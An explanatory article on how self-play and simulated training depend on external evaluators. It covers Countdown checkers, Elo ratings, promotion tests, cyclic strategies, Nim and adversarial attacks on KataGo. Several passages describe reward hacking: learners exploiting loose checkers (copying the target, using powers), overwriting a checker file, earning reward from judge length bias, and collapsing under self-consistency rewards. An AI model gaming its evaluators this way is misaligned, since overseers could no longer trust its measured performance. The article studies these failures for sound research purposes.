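# How self-play and simulated training use bounded tasks and external evaluators to measure improvement

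## What must self-play and simulated training get from outside the learner?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves by trial and error. In each situation, the learner chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, which grades the action but does not show what a better one would have been. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a language model might receive 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one. The learner's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In modern systems, the policy is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, and training adjusts those weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

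Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and human opponents, human-written exercises and physical robots supply them slowly. Self-play and simulated training can supply them faster. In self-play, the learner's own copies or roles provide its opponents or tasks. In simulated training, a program such as a physics model of a robot arm imitates the real task, so the learner can fail many times without breaking anything. Both methods let the learner produce much of its own experience, but that experience alone doesn't show whether it is improving. Training therefore needs an external evaluator, which is a source of judgments that doesn't depend on the learner's beliefs and isn't changed by its training. Examples include the rules of chess and a program that checks sums.

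### Two practices under one name

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, characterise self-play by agents' interactions with copies or past versions of themselves. The simplest case is a symmetric, zero-sum game such as chess or Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent gets stronger whenever the learner does. The target in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

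Researchers have since used the term "self-play" more loosely. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of AlphaGo-style search methods in applications other than games, found that the term had no accepted definition and that many authors claimed to use self-play although their policy never played against another version of itself.

With language models, self-play usually means a proposer-solver loop, in which one role writes tasks and the other attempts them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the task is to predict what a short Python program prints. One model plays both roles under different prompts. The proposer writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. A filter called the data gate then controls which tasks enter the training pool. In its strict setting, it admits only programs that run and give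 the same output twice. The solver predicts the output, and both roles receive rewards that are used to update the shared weights. The solver receives 1 for matching the recorded output. The proposer receives one minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts, so its reward is higher for tasks the solver fails more often.

Some researchers doubt that these loops should be called self-play. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, treat them as a model synthesising its own training data. Their slides for the paper list the differences from a real game: the loops are not zero-sum, have no Nash equilibrium and are more like an automatic curriculum. The objection fits some designs better than others. When the interpreter grades both roles in the loop of Pu and colleagues, the expected rewards of proposer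 and solver on any one task add up to exactly one, so their interests are directly opposed, as in chess. But that solver trains on a pool of old and new tasks together, and other designs reward the proposer most when the solver succeeds about half the time, so the proposer isn't trying to beat the solver as a chess player would.

The rules of chess determine the winner no matter who plays, but when a model invents a question, nobody has yet established the right answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) argues that there is no inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's, since both roles usually start from the same pretrained model. This is why Pu and colleagues need the interpreter.

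### Schaul's closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Schaul (2024) describes a closed system, with no inputs or outputs, containing an agent that changes over time. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. If performance keeps rising, Schaul calls the system and observer together an improvement process. If the agent's outputs also shape what it later learns from, the process is self-improvement. Because the system is closed, the agent cannot receive the observer's assessment. It has to learn from proxies inside the system for the performance the observer cares about, such as a reward function or a learned critic.

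"External" can therefore mean outside the whole system, as Schaul's observer is, or outside the learner but inside the system, as a proof checker can be. In Schaul's own example, the system contains an agent that writes mathematics, a collection of conjectures, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The agent earns +1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection, and it may also formulate lemmas to use along the way. The observer wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Training never alters Lean, and the agent's confidence in a proof doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it. But the reward is still only a proxy for the performance the observer cares about, because an agent could keep collecting points for easy conjectures and never come near the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul grants that mathematics avoids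 most of the difficulty with feedback, so the gap between proxy and performance should be wider in other fields.

Schaul argues, without running experiments, that self-improvement has three necessary conditions. The first is feedback that stays aligned with the observer as the agent changes, and that is not too sparse, noisy or late to learn from. The second is coverage. A self-improving agent determines the distribution of its own data, and it has to keep that data broad wherever the observer cares about the result. Good feedback cannot guarantee this, because the agent may never try the behaviour that the reward would favour. Its data may also narrow over time, as in model collapse, where models trained repeatedly on model-made data lose accuracy or diversity. The third condition is scale, meaning enough computation, memory and experience. Schaul thinks scale is probably a temporary constraint,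 given what reinforcement learning has achieved with large budgets. Liu and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that a loop without outside material is limited by the information already in the system, and that it should search for new documents and contexts.

The feedback condition matters most in what follows because nothing inside the loop can repair a breach of it. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning corrects only behaviour. A policy that makes a mistake loses reward and moves away from the mistake, but the training update takes the reward as given and makes whatever earned it more likely. If a faulty checker passes a certain kind of wrong answer, a policy that produces one receives full reward and the update reinforces it. Nothing in the learner's records distinguishes this reward from the reward for a correct answer. More training makes the fault worse, and the learner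 can't detect it because it has nothing to compare the reward with.

### A puzzle that a few lines of code can check

Games and puzzles are popular settings for this kind of training because they are bounded tasks. Explicit rules set the legal actions, the end point and the score, and starting again takes almost no effort.

Researchers often train language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to make a target. *LLM-First Search* (2025) describes the puzzle as a series of moves, each of which combines two of the remaining numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and puts the result back. To make 93 from 25, 4 and 7, for example, the player can multiply 25 by 4, which leaves 100 and 7, and then subtract 7 from 100. Play ends when the player reaches the target or runs out of moves, and the reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise.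 New puzzles are plentiful, and *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) used a training set of 327,680.

Three numbers allow at most 108 two-move sequences, because there are three pairs to choose from, six ways to combine each pair, and six ways to combine the two numbers that remain. Seven numbers allow about 2.6 billion six-move sequences, but checking a proposed answer still takes only six operations. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei describes this gap between solving and checking, and argues that the ease of training a system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

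*Right in the Right Way* (2026) prints a complete Countdown checker, a short Python function. It extracts the numbers from the proposed expression and compares them with the numbers given. It rejects any character other than digits, spaces, arithmetic signs, brackets and the decimal point. It then evaluates the expression and accepts a result within 0.00001 of the target. For a target of 93, the expression 25 × 4 − 7 passes all these checks. Without the comparison of numbers, the expression "93" would also pass, so a learner could earn full reward by copying the target.

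Even the complete function is slightly looser than the puzzle's rules, which allow only the four basic operations. It permits asterisks, and Python reads two in a row as a power, so given 2 and 3 and a target of 8 it would accept `2**3`. The rules also vary, so someone has to specify which version the learner is playing. This version requires every number to be used, while the verifier in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) lets the player leave numbers unused and checks each step of the derivation separately.

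An essay has no list of legal moves and no fixed point at which it is finished, and competent readers disagree about its quality. Wei names five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Countdown has the first four, and averaging over many puzzles supplies the fifth. An essay lacks the first, and Wei adds that fact-checking every statement in one may take longer than writing it.

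The usual substitute is a second language model that grades the essay. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites about 80% agreement between such judges and humans, but also biases towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and the judge's own output. A learner trained against such a judge can therefore earn reward for length. Wei notes that preparing an answer key for competition mathematics, or a good set of test cases for code, can bring these tasks closer to Countdown by making answers easier to check.

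### Reward and measurement

An evaluator can supply the reward that changes the policy, and it can measure whether the policy has improved. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) separates these two uses in its Countdown experiments. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the proper format and 0 for anything else, while improvement is measured on held-out puzzles. The 0.1 reward gives a weak model credit for proper formatting, but it also means that the average reward can differ from the share of puzzles solved. A model that solves 30% of the puzzles and formats the rest correctly averages 0.37, and a model that solves none can still rise from 0 to 0.1 by learning the format.

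More generally, training favours whatever raises the score, including the evaluator's mistakes. A checker that errs on one answer in a hundred before training may err far more often afterwards, because the policy has moved towards the answers the checker misjudges. In an extreme case, Pu and colleagues switched off the data gate and replaced the interpreter's check with a self-consistency reward, which scores each answer by the share of the model's 16 answers that agree with it. Agreement was almost total within roughly 200 steps, while accuracy started at about 0.14 and ended at 0.007. The reward curve alone would have suggested a nearly perfect solver, but the researchers could see the failure because they had kept the interpreter as a separate measure. Simulators carry the same risk. The score inside training can keep rising when real performance does not, which is known as proxy drift.

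In symmetric games, the reward is a poor measure of improvement even when every game is scored correctly. A policy that plays an exact copy of itself wins half of the decisive games, however strong it is. To measure progress, the developers of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from self-play alone, needed to play different versions against each other and calculate Elo ratings from the results. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the probability that one version will beat the other. Similarly, a solver's pass rate can stay flat while the solver improves if the proposer keeps making the tasks harder.

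Schaul says the observer can measure the agent by watching it passively, which works if the relevant tasks come up anyway. The observer can also clone the agent and test the clone on chosen tasks, so that nothing the clone does affects the original. A held-out test is of the second kind, and *Random Policy Valuation* kept 1,024 unseen puzzles for it. Unseen puzzles expose a model that has memorised answers, but they don't expose a fault in the checker if the same checker marks both the training and test puzzles, since a model that had learned to slip in powers would score well on each. Catching that takes a second checker or a person who reads the answers.

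Real projects are also less closed than Schaul's system. When developers compare several training runs and keep the one with the best held-out score, they let the observer's verdict influence the system, and if they do this often enough, the test becomes part of the training. Schaul expects the builders of very capable systems to keep checking and adjusting them throughout, which seems sensible, so they will need fresh tests.

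### How the evaluators compare

Chen and colleagues rank the signals used for training language models. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, then the results of running code, then learned judges, and last a model's own confidence or self-consistency. Signals lower on the list are less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with signals higher on the list, but they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The table below adds game rules and simulators. It lists independence and accuracy separately because a crude simulator can be entirely independent of the learner and still be wrong.

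| Evaluator | Independence from the learner | Accuracy | Coverage | Cost of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Full | Exact on who won; no information about other opponents | One game | Negligible |
| Code executor | Full, if the learner cannot alter the tests | Exact on what the program did; tests can miss errors | Programs, and puzzles that code can check | Low |
| Proof checker | Full | Sound for the formal statement, which may not capture what its author meant | Formal mathematics and formally specified software | Usually low, once someone has formalised the statement |
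| Simulator | Full, while its code stays fixed | Exact on the simulated task; only as good as the model on the real one | Tasks that someone has modelled | From low to high, plus the cost of building it |
| Frozen judge model | Partial: fixed weights, but often similar training data and biases | Approximate, and open to exploitation | Almost any text | One run of the judge |
| Learner's own votes | None | Measures agreement, which may or may not follow truth | Any question whose answers a program can compare | Little beyond the answers that training already samples |

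The condition in the executor's row matters in practice. The prompt in *Right in the Right Way* shows the model an answer file and a checker file, and tells it to modify only the answer file. If the model's output could overwrite the checker file, the Python interpreter would no longer be an external evaluator. Incomplete tests are a separate weakness. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a solver can exploit an imperfect verifier, and that the damage then spreads to any curriculum that depends on the solver's results. Work on code generation typically relies on unit tests, which try a program on a limited set of cases. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses formal verification instead.

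Of the rows in the table, the learner's votes are the hardest to judge because they sometimes work. *Self-Questioning Language Models* uses majority voting for arithmetic, where checking a sum is about as hard as computing it, so a separate check by the same model would add little. If the model's most common answer is usually right, voting marks answers fairly well even when individual answers are unreliable. The votes cannot show whether the most common answer is usually right on a new kind of problem, since 16 identical wrong answers earn the same full reward as 16 identical right ones.

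## What does a rating earned in self-play games measure?

Since a self-play program's win rate against itself stays near 50%, developers usually track its progress with Elo ratings, a system from tournament chess. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the Elo model puts the higher-rated player's chance of winning at

`P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))`

A win rate *p* corresponds to a rating gap *d* of 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Since *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of winning, each 400-point increase in the gap multiplies those odds by ten.

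| Win rate | 50% | 55% | 60% | 64% | 75% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | 0 | 35 | 70 | 100 | 191 | 241 | 382 | 798 |

Only the differences between players' ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no predicted result, so a scale needs an anchor, such as a program whose rating is already known. If one player beats another 100–0, no finite rating difference best fits the result. Rating the winner then requires games against other opponents or a statistical assumption that rules out extreme values.

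A rating also describes a whole player under particular conditions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 when it combined its neural network with a search through possible continuations. The same network scored only 3,055 when it skipped the search and played the move to which it gave the highest probability. (Their paper prints the Elo formula with *e* in place of 10, which would make a 200-point lead worth a 62% win rate. Elsewhere it gives 75%, which fits the usual scale.)

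Rating gaps in different games aren't comparable either. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100-game matches against a leading program in each game, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none at chess, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 at shogi. If a draw counts as half a win, the chess result corresponds to a gap of 100 points and the shogi result to about 400. The chess gap is smaller, even though AlphaZero never lost, because most of the games were drawn.

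### AlphaGo Zero's promotion test

AlphaGo Zero used game results to decide which network would produce its training data. After every 1,000 training steps, the system saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint played 400 games against the current best network and took its place if it won more than 55% of them. The best network generated the self-play games, 25,000 in each iteration, and was the opponent for later checkpoints. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50% "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

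A win rate of 55% corresponds to 35 Elo points. When two networks are equally strong, the standard error of the win rate over 400 games is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the 55% threshold is two standard errors above an even score. An equally strong network passes about one time in fifty if it needs 221 wins, and about one time in forty if 220 are enough. These odds assume that the games are independent, but the evaluator always played the move that its search had visited most, so some games may have followed similar lines. In that case, an equally strong network would pass by chance more often.

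The test also usually rejects small improvements. A network that is 20 points stronger than the champion wins 53% of its games and passes less than one time in five. Training continued whether or not a checkpoint passed, so several small gains could add up to enough for a later checkpoint to pass.

AlphaZero's developers dropped the test and kept one network, which they updated continually, generating games with the latest weights. They give little reason for the change. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 at Go, so the test evidently wasn't essential. It is harder to say whether dropping it helped, because AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero, and the algorithms differed in other ways. The match was also short, since 60 wins in 100 games is only two standard errors from even, the same distance as 55% in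 400 games.

In both programs, the rules of Go still determined the winner of each training game. AlphaZero's developers continued to measure progress outside the training loop by running a tournament among saved versions and an outside program whose published rating anchored the scale.

### Why chained ratings rise too fast

The least compute-intensive way to rate a series of champions is to add up the rating gaps from their promotion matches. The total is biased upwards because it includes the inflated scores of lucky candidates but leaves out equally strong candidates that were unlucky and weren't promoted.

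Suppose training has stalled, and 700 checkpoints, as many as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced, are all exactly as strong as the champion. About 14 of them will still pass by chance, by winning at least 221 of 400 games. Each pass adds at least 36 points, so the rating at the end of the chain will rise by more than 500 points without any improvement in play. Developers can remove this bias by playing new games after each promotion and using only those games to rate the new champion.

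Ratings can also be inflated because the players are closely related, and fresh games don't correct this. A network that has learned from the champion's games may exploit habits that other opponents don't share. When Silver and colleagues calculated their final ratings, they included AlphaGo's matches against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They explain that the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

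In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) estimated this kind of inflation. They trained a program on a small 9×9 Go board to maximise its winning margin, and promoted each network that won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best. From the 4th promoted network to the 56th, ratings based on these matches rose from 1,086 to 4,720. They also compared the networks with those of SAI, a Go program from a separate training run. This rough calibration put the same two networks at 1,000 and 2,950, a gain of 1,950 points instead of 3,634.

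The excess is about 32 points per promotion. Luck in the promotion test would add only about a dozen points to a typical network improving at the calibrated rate, so most of the excess probably has other causes. One possible cause is that the networks are related, and another is that the two sets of games used different amounts of search per move. The estimate is rough because Pasqualini and colleagues did this calibration only to choose suitable opponents for later matches.

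Their results also raise a doubt about the reference scale. The best network won 98.5% of its games against an SAI network rated about 2,000, 92.5% against one rated 2,500, 48% against one rated 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated 3,500. By the Elo formula, these results put the same player at roughly 2,730, 2,940, 2,990 and 3,210. The weakest and strongest of these SAI networks are rated 1,500 points apart, but the win rates against them imply a gap of only about 1,020. SAI's ratings may therefore be stretched too, or the players may differ in ways that a single number can't express.

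### When every version beats the last and none is stronger

A game might have three styles of play that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each in 80% of games. If training starts with a rock policy and each new version learns to beat its predecessor, the second version plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again.

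Every new version would easily pass AlphaGo Zero's promotion test. Each step would add 241 points to the chained rating, for a total of about 722 over three steps. Odds of 4 to 1 at each step multiply to 64 to 1, so the Elo formula predicts that the fourth version would beat the first in 98% of games. But the two versions are the same strategy, so each would win half. Longer matches wouldn't correct this error, because it isn't due to chance.

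A win-rate matrix, in which every version plays every other, exposes the problem:

| Win rate of | against rock | against paper | against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Paper | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Scissors | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Elo ratings fitted to the whole table come out equal, which correctly indicates that nobody has made progress. But equal ratings also predict an even match between any two styles, when in fact each of those matches is lopsided. A developer has to look at the individual cells to see the cycle.

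*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, one strength score per player accounts for every match-up. In the cyclic part, each player's advantages and disadvantages cancel out. For a finite table of results, a player's transitive strength is its average advantage over everyone in the table, itself included. Subtracting the differences in strength from the original advantages leaves the cyclic part.

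In practice, cycles may be partial. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 in 85% of games, a lead of 300 points, and version 3 beats version 2 by the same margin, but version 3 beats version 1 in only 70% of games, a lead of 150 points. The three versions' average advantages are −150, 0 and 150, so transitive strength rises by 150 points at each step, and the other 150 points of each 300-point lead are cyclic. Adding up the promotion matches would put version 3 ahead of version 1 by 600 points, but its transitive lead is 300 points and its lead in direct games is 150. Every version beats all the earlier ones, so a developer who checked only for outright reversals would miss the cycle.

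The averages also depend on which players are in the table. If a second rock player joins the three styles above, paper's average advantage rises from 0 to 60 points and scissors' falls to −60, although no player has changed how it plays. Self-play produces many near-copies, so the ratings depend on which checkpoints are included.

### How large a population does training need?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, use a spinning top to describe how transitive strength and cycles combine in games that people actually play. Height represents transitive strength, and the width at a given height represents the variety of strategies that are about equally strong and beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow among the weakest strategies, widest at intermediate strength and narrow again near perfect play.

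The width matters for choosing training opponents. A learner that trains only against paper can succeed by switching to scissors, without gaining any transitive strength. If it has to beat rock, paper and scissors at once, none of the three styles is enough, and it has to find a stronger way to play. The pool of opponents therefore needs to be large enough to cover the cycles at the learner's current level. In the spinning-top picture, the pool needs to be largest at intermediate strength and can shrink as play approaches perfection.

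This problem seems to have been less serious in Go than the rock-paper-scissors example might suggest. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. A smooth Elo curve is weak evidence on its own, since the chained rating in the rock-paper-scissors example also rises in even steps. Stronger evidence comes from a match in which AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a version trained partly on human games, by 89 games to 11. Their ratings from a separate tournament with much faster games were 327 points apart, which predicts about 87 wins in 100.

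### Wider pools in practice

One remedy is to rate each new version against a fixed pool of reference players. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. Because the reference players stay the same, a change in the win rate against them reflects a change in the learner. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a pool containing only rock would give successive win rates of 50%, 80%, 20% and 50%, making the return to the start obvious. Once the learner beats everyone in the pool, the win rate can no longer show improvement, so developers have to add stronger players as training goes on.

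OpenAI Five also trained against older versions of itself, which made it less likely to forget how to beat them. It played about 20% of its games against these versions and the rest against the latest one.

In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) combines a win-rate matrix with a test of past-opponent sampling. ShuttleArena is a simulated game of singles badminton in which each episode is one rally and the only reward is for winning it. Ding saved a checkpoint every 200,000 training steps, up to 6 million, and used the 30 checkpoints as fixed opponents. Each cell of the matrix is a checkpoint's win rate over 200 rallies against one opponent.

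Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but the matrix also contains patches where they don't. Ding describes these as style-dependent match-ups and "possible non-transitivity". That caution is justified because, near an even score, a 200-rally cell has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, too wide to reliably distinguish an equal opponent from one that is 50 Elo points stronger. In a row of 30 cells, chance alone should put one or two outside that margin. A patch of neighbouring cells that deviate in the same direction is better evidence than a single surprising cell. Averaging a whole row would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points but would also hide any cycle.

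For the first 3 million steps, Ding drew opponents mainly from the most recent checkpoints. Training then split into two branches. One kept to recent opponents, while the other drew 70% of its opponents from the longer history of checkpoints and most of the rest from recent checkpoints and simple hand-written players. Across five independent runs, the recent-opponent branch's average rating levelled off at around 3 million steps, while the broader branch's kept rising until 5 or 6 million.

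Ding concludes that broader sampling delays apparent saturation in this setting. The theory of cycles would predict this, but the experiment doesn't establish that cycles caused it. The broader branch also met hand-written opponents more often, and its training opponents may have resembled those in the rating pool more closely.

Ratings from a shared pool can also be used to test one part of a policy. After each shot, ShuttleArena's learner chooses where on the court to wait for the reply. Ding replaced this choice with a central position and left the shot-selection policy unchanged. The average rating fell from 1,683 to 1,429, a gap that corresponds to an 81% win rate for the learned positioning.

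In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) evaluate QZero, a Go program that learns without search, using a measure that takes less computation. They keep a pool of past networks and record the newest network's last ten results against each. They then add up its win rates against these networks. Ten games give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points for the win rate against any one opponent, but much of this noise cancels out in the sum.

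Over training, the sum rose in a nearly straight line, which Liu and Wang interpret as steady improvement with no sign of saturation. If the pool grows at a constant rate, whether the line shows improvement depends on its slope. An improving learner eventually beats almost every old network, so each addition to the pool raises the sum by about one. A stalled learner still wins half its games against copies of itself, so each addition raises the sum by a half. A stall would therefore make the line less steep, but the sum would keep rising. The sum can also be used to detect a learner that is going in a cycle, because it would win only about half its games against its past versions while still beating its immediate predecessor.

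A program's rating against its own earlier versions cannot reveal a weakness that none of them exploits, as later attacks on the Go program KataGo showed. The rating also doesn't show how the program compares with human players. To measure that, Liu and Wang entered QZero on an online Go platform, where its rank against humans settled at 5-dan, or an estimated Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, whose network is rated about 2,200 without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui is rated 3,144 with search, so the comparison holds only for play without it.

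## How do outside opponents and solved games test a self-play agent?

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the 1990s, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated each side's chances of winning from any position. After each turn, training moved the earlier estimates towards the latest one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result. Matches against people could show how well it played compared with humans.

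Backgammon experts usually play for points, and either player can offer to double the stakes during a game. In its first matches with experts, TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games, or about 0.25 points a game. The 1992 version lost 7 points over 38 games, and the 1993 version lost one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. This improvement didn't come from self-play alone, because the 1992 version also began considering the opponent's replies before choosing a move.

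The matches also exposed a weakness in TD-Gammon's doubling that self-play could not have revealed, because the network trained on games without doubling. The program instead decided when to double by putting the network's estimates into a separate formula. In a 100-game match in 1998, TD-Gammon lost to the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by 8 points, after a mistaken double lost it 32 points in one game.

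Without that game, TD-Gammon would have finished 24 points ahead, which shows how little a short match can establish. A later analysis estimated that TD-Gammon lost 0.050 points a game through its choice of moves, compared with 0.183 for Davis. The analysis used rollouts, in which a program plays out a position many times and averages the results, so the estimates depended on the accuracy of another backgammon program.

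Outside play can also confirm that a move learned through self-play works against opponents other than the program itself. With certain opening rolls, experts used to favor slotting, which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position. TD-Gammon chose a safer move. Tournament players tried that move with success, and within a few years it had largely replaced slotting.

### Marking every move in Nim

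Human opponents can punish only the mistakes they recognise, but in a solved game, where mathematicians have worked out perfect play, a researcher can check every move. In Nim, a simple example, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the best move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column contains an even number of ones, the nim-sum is zero and the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. With heaps of 1, 3 and 5, the winning move is to take three counters from the heap of 5:

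| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First heap | 1 = 001 | 1 = 001 |
| Second heap | 3 = 011 | 3 = 011 |
| Third heap | 5 = 101 | 2 = 010 |
| Ones in each column | 1, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 2 |

The opponent has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can then make all the columns even again. An empty board has no ones in any column, so the player who keeps making the columns even eventually takes the last counter.

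In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game began with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger games added heaps of 11 and 13. Each agent had a policy network to suggest moves, a value network to predict the winner, and a search that used both. They rated each new version against all its predecessors and compared the networks' output with the nim-sum rule.

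| Heaps | Possible positions | Self-play Elo | Policy network's choice of move | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | Much better than random | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Better than random, by less | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Rose, then levelled off after about 420 iterations | Almost the same as random | About 50% |

The seven-heap agent became better at beating earlier versions of itself while its policy network remained almost useless at identifying the best move. An agent can gain rating points this way if its opponents haven't learned the winning rule either, because it only has to make slightly fewer mistakes than they do.

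A network that labeled every five-heap position a win would match the value network's 90% accuracy, because by the nim-sum rule exactly 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. The policy results are more informative because most moves in a winning position are wrong.

Even the five-heap agent's policy network was right in some positions and wrong in others. In the opening position, it gave 97.9% probability to the winning move, taking the entire heap of 9. But if the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of 7, the heaps become 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of 9. The network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight. The search didn't correct the mistake, because it spent only about nine of its 4.2 million simulations on the winning move.

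Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it can get the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it can find the best move in any legal position. A champion can win by steering every game into positions it knows, so it can earn a high Elo rating from complete games even if it would make errors in the positions it avoids.

Two control experiments suggest why Nim was so hard. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap agent's networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and a network learned this within ten training iterations. The hard part therefore seems to be learning whether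 a column contains an odd or even number of ones, which a change to a single heap can reverse.

The experiments show that an agent's self-play rating can rise while its knowledge of the best move is still near random. They don't show that self-play must fail at Nim. Zhou and Riis used a small recurrent network that processes the heaps in order, although the order doesn't affect the best move, and they acknowledge that a better-suited architecture might do better. The lookup table worked only on a board small enough for training to visit most positions.

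### How much could the best opponent win?

In most games, no simple rule identifies the best move, but a researcher can still ask how badly a fixed policy would do against the opponent best suited to beating it. Game theorists call that opponent a best response. For a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy π is

`exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v`

Here, *u*(σ, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays strategy σ against the policy π, and *v* is the payoff the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. An exploitability of zero means no opponent can do better against the policy than against perfect play.

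Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the game's value, *v*, is zero. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a game. Always playing rock gains nothing, and always playing scissors loses 0.25 a game. Paper is the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. The player would still break even against a pool with equal numbers of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors opponents, so an average score against that pool would not reveal this weakness.

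Poker researchers have calculated exploitability for a game of practical interest. Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported a strategy whose exploitability was less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that begin a hand) per game. They found the strategy through counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play in which each side gradually shifts towards the actions it would have done better to choose. A separate calculation worked through the game to find the best response, and showed that even an opponent who knew the whole strategy would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per game on average.

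The best-response calculation is a much stronger test than a match because it covers every possible opponent, but it is impractical for most games. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for any program to work through. Researchers can instead train an adversary to beat the policy. Since a best response would do at least as well as the adversary, the adversary's result gives a lower bound on exploitability. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games has an average payoff of 0.946. If the players alternate colours, *v* is zero by symmetry, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1, apart from sampling error. If the adversary fails, the policy may still have a serious weakness that the training didn't find.

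### Training an adversary against KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of it. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

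The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer-Go scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

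They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

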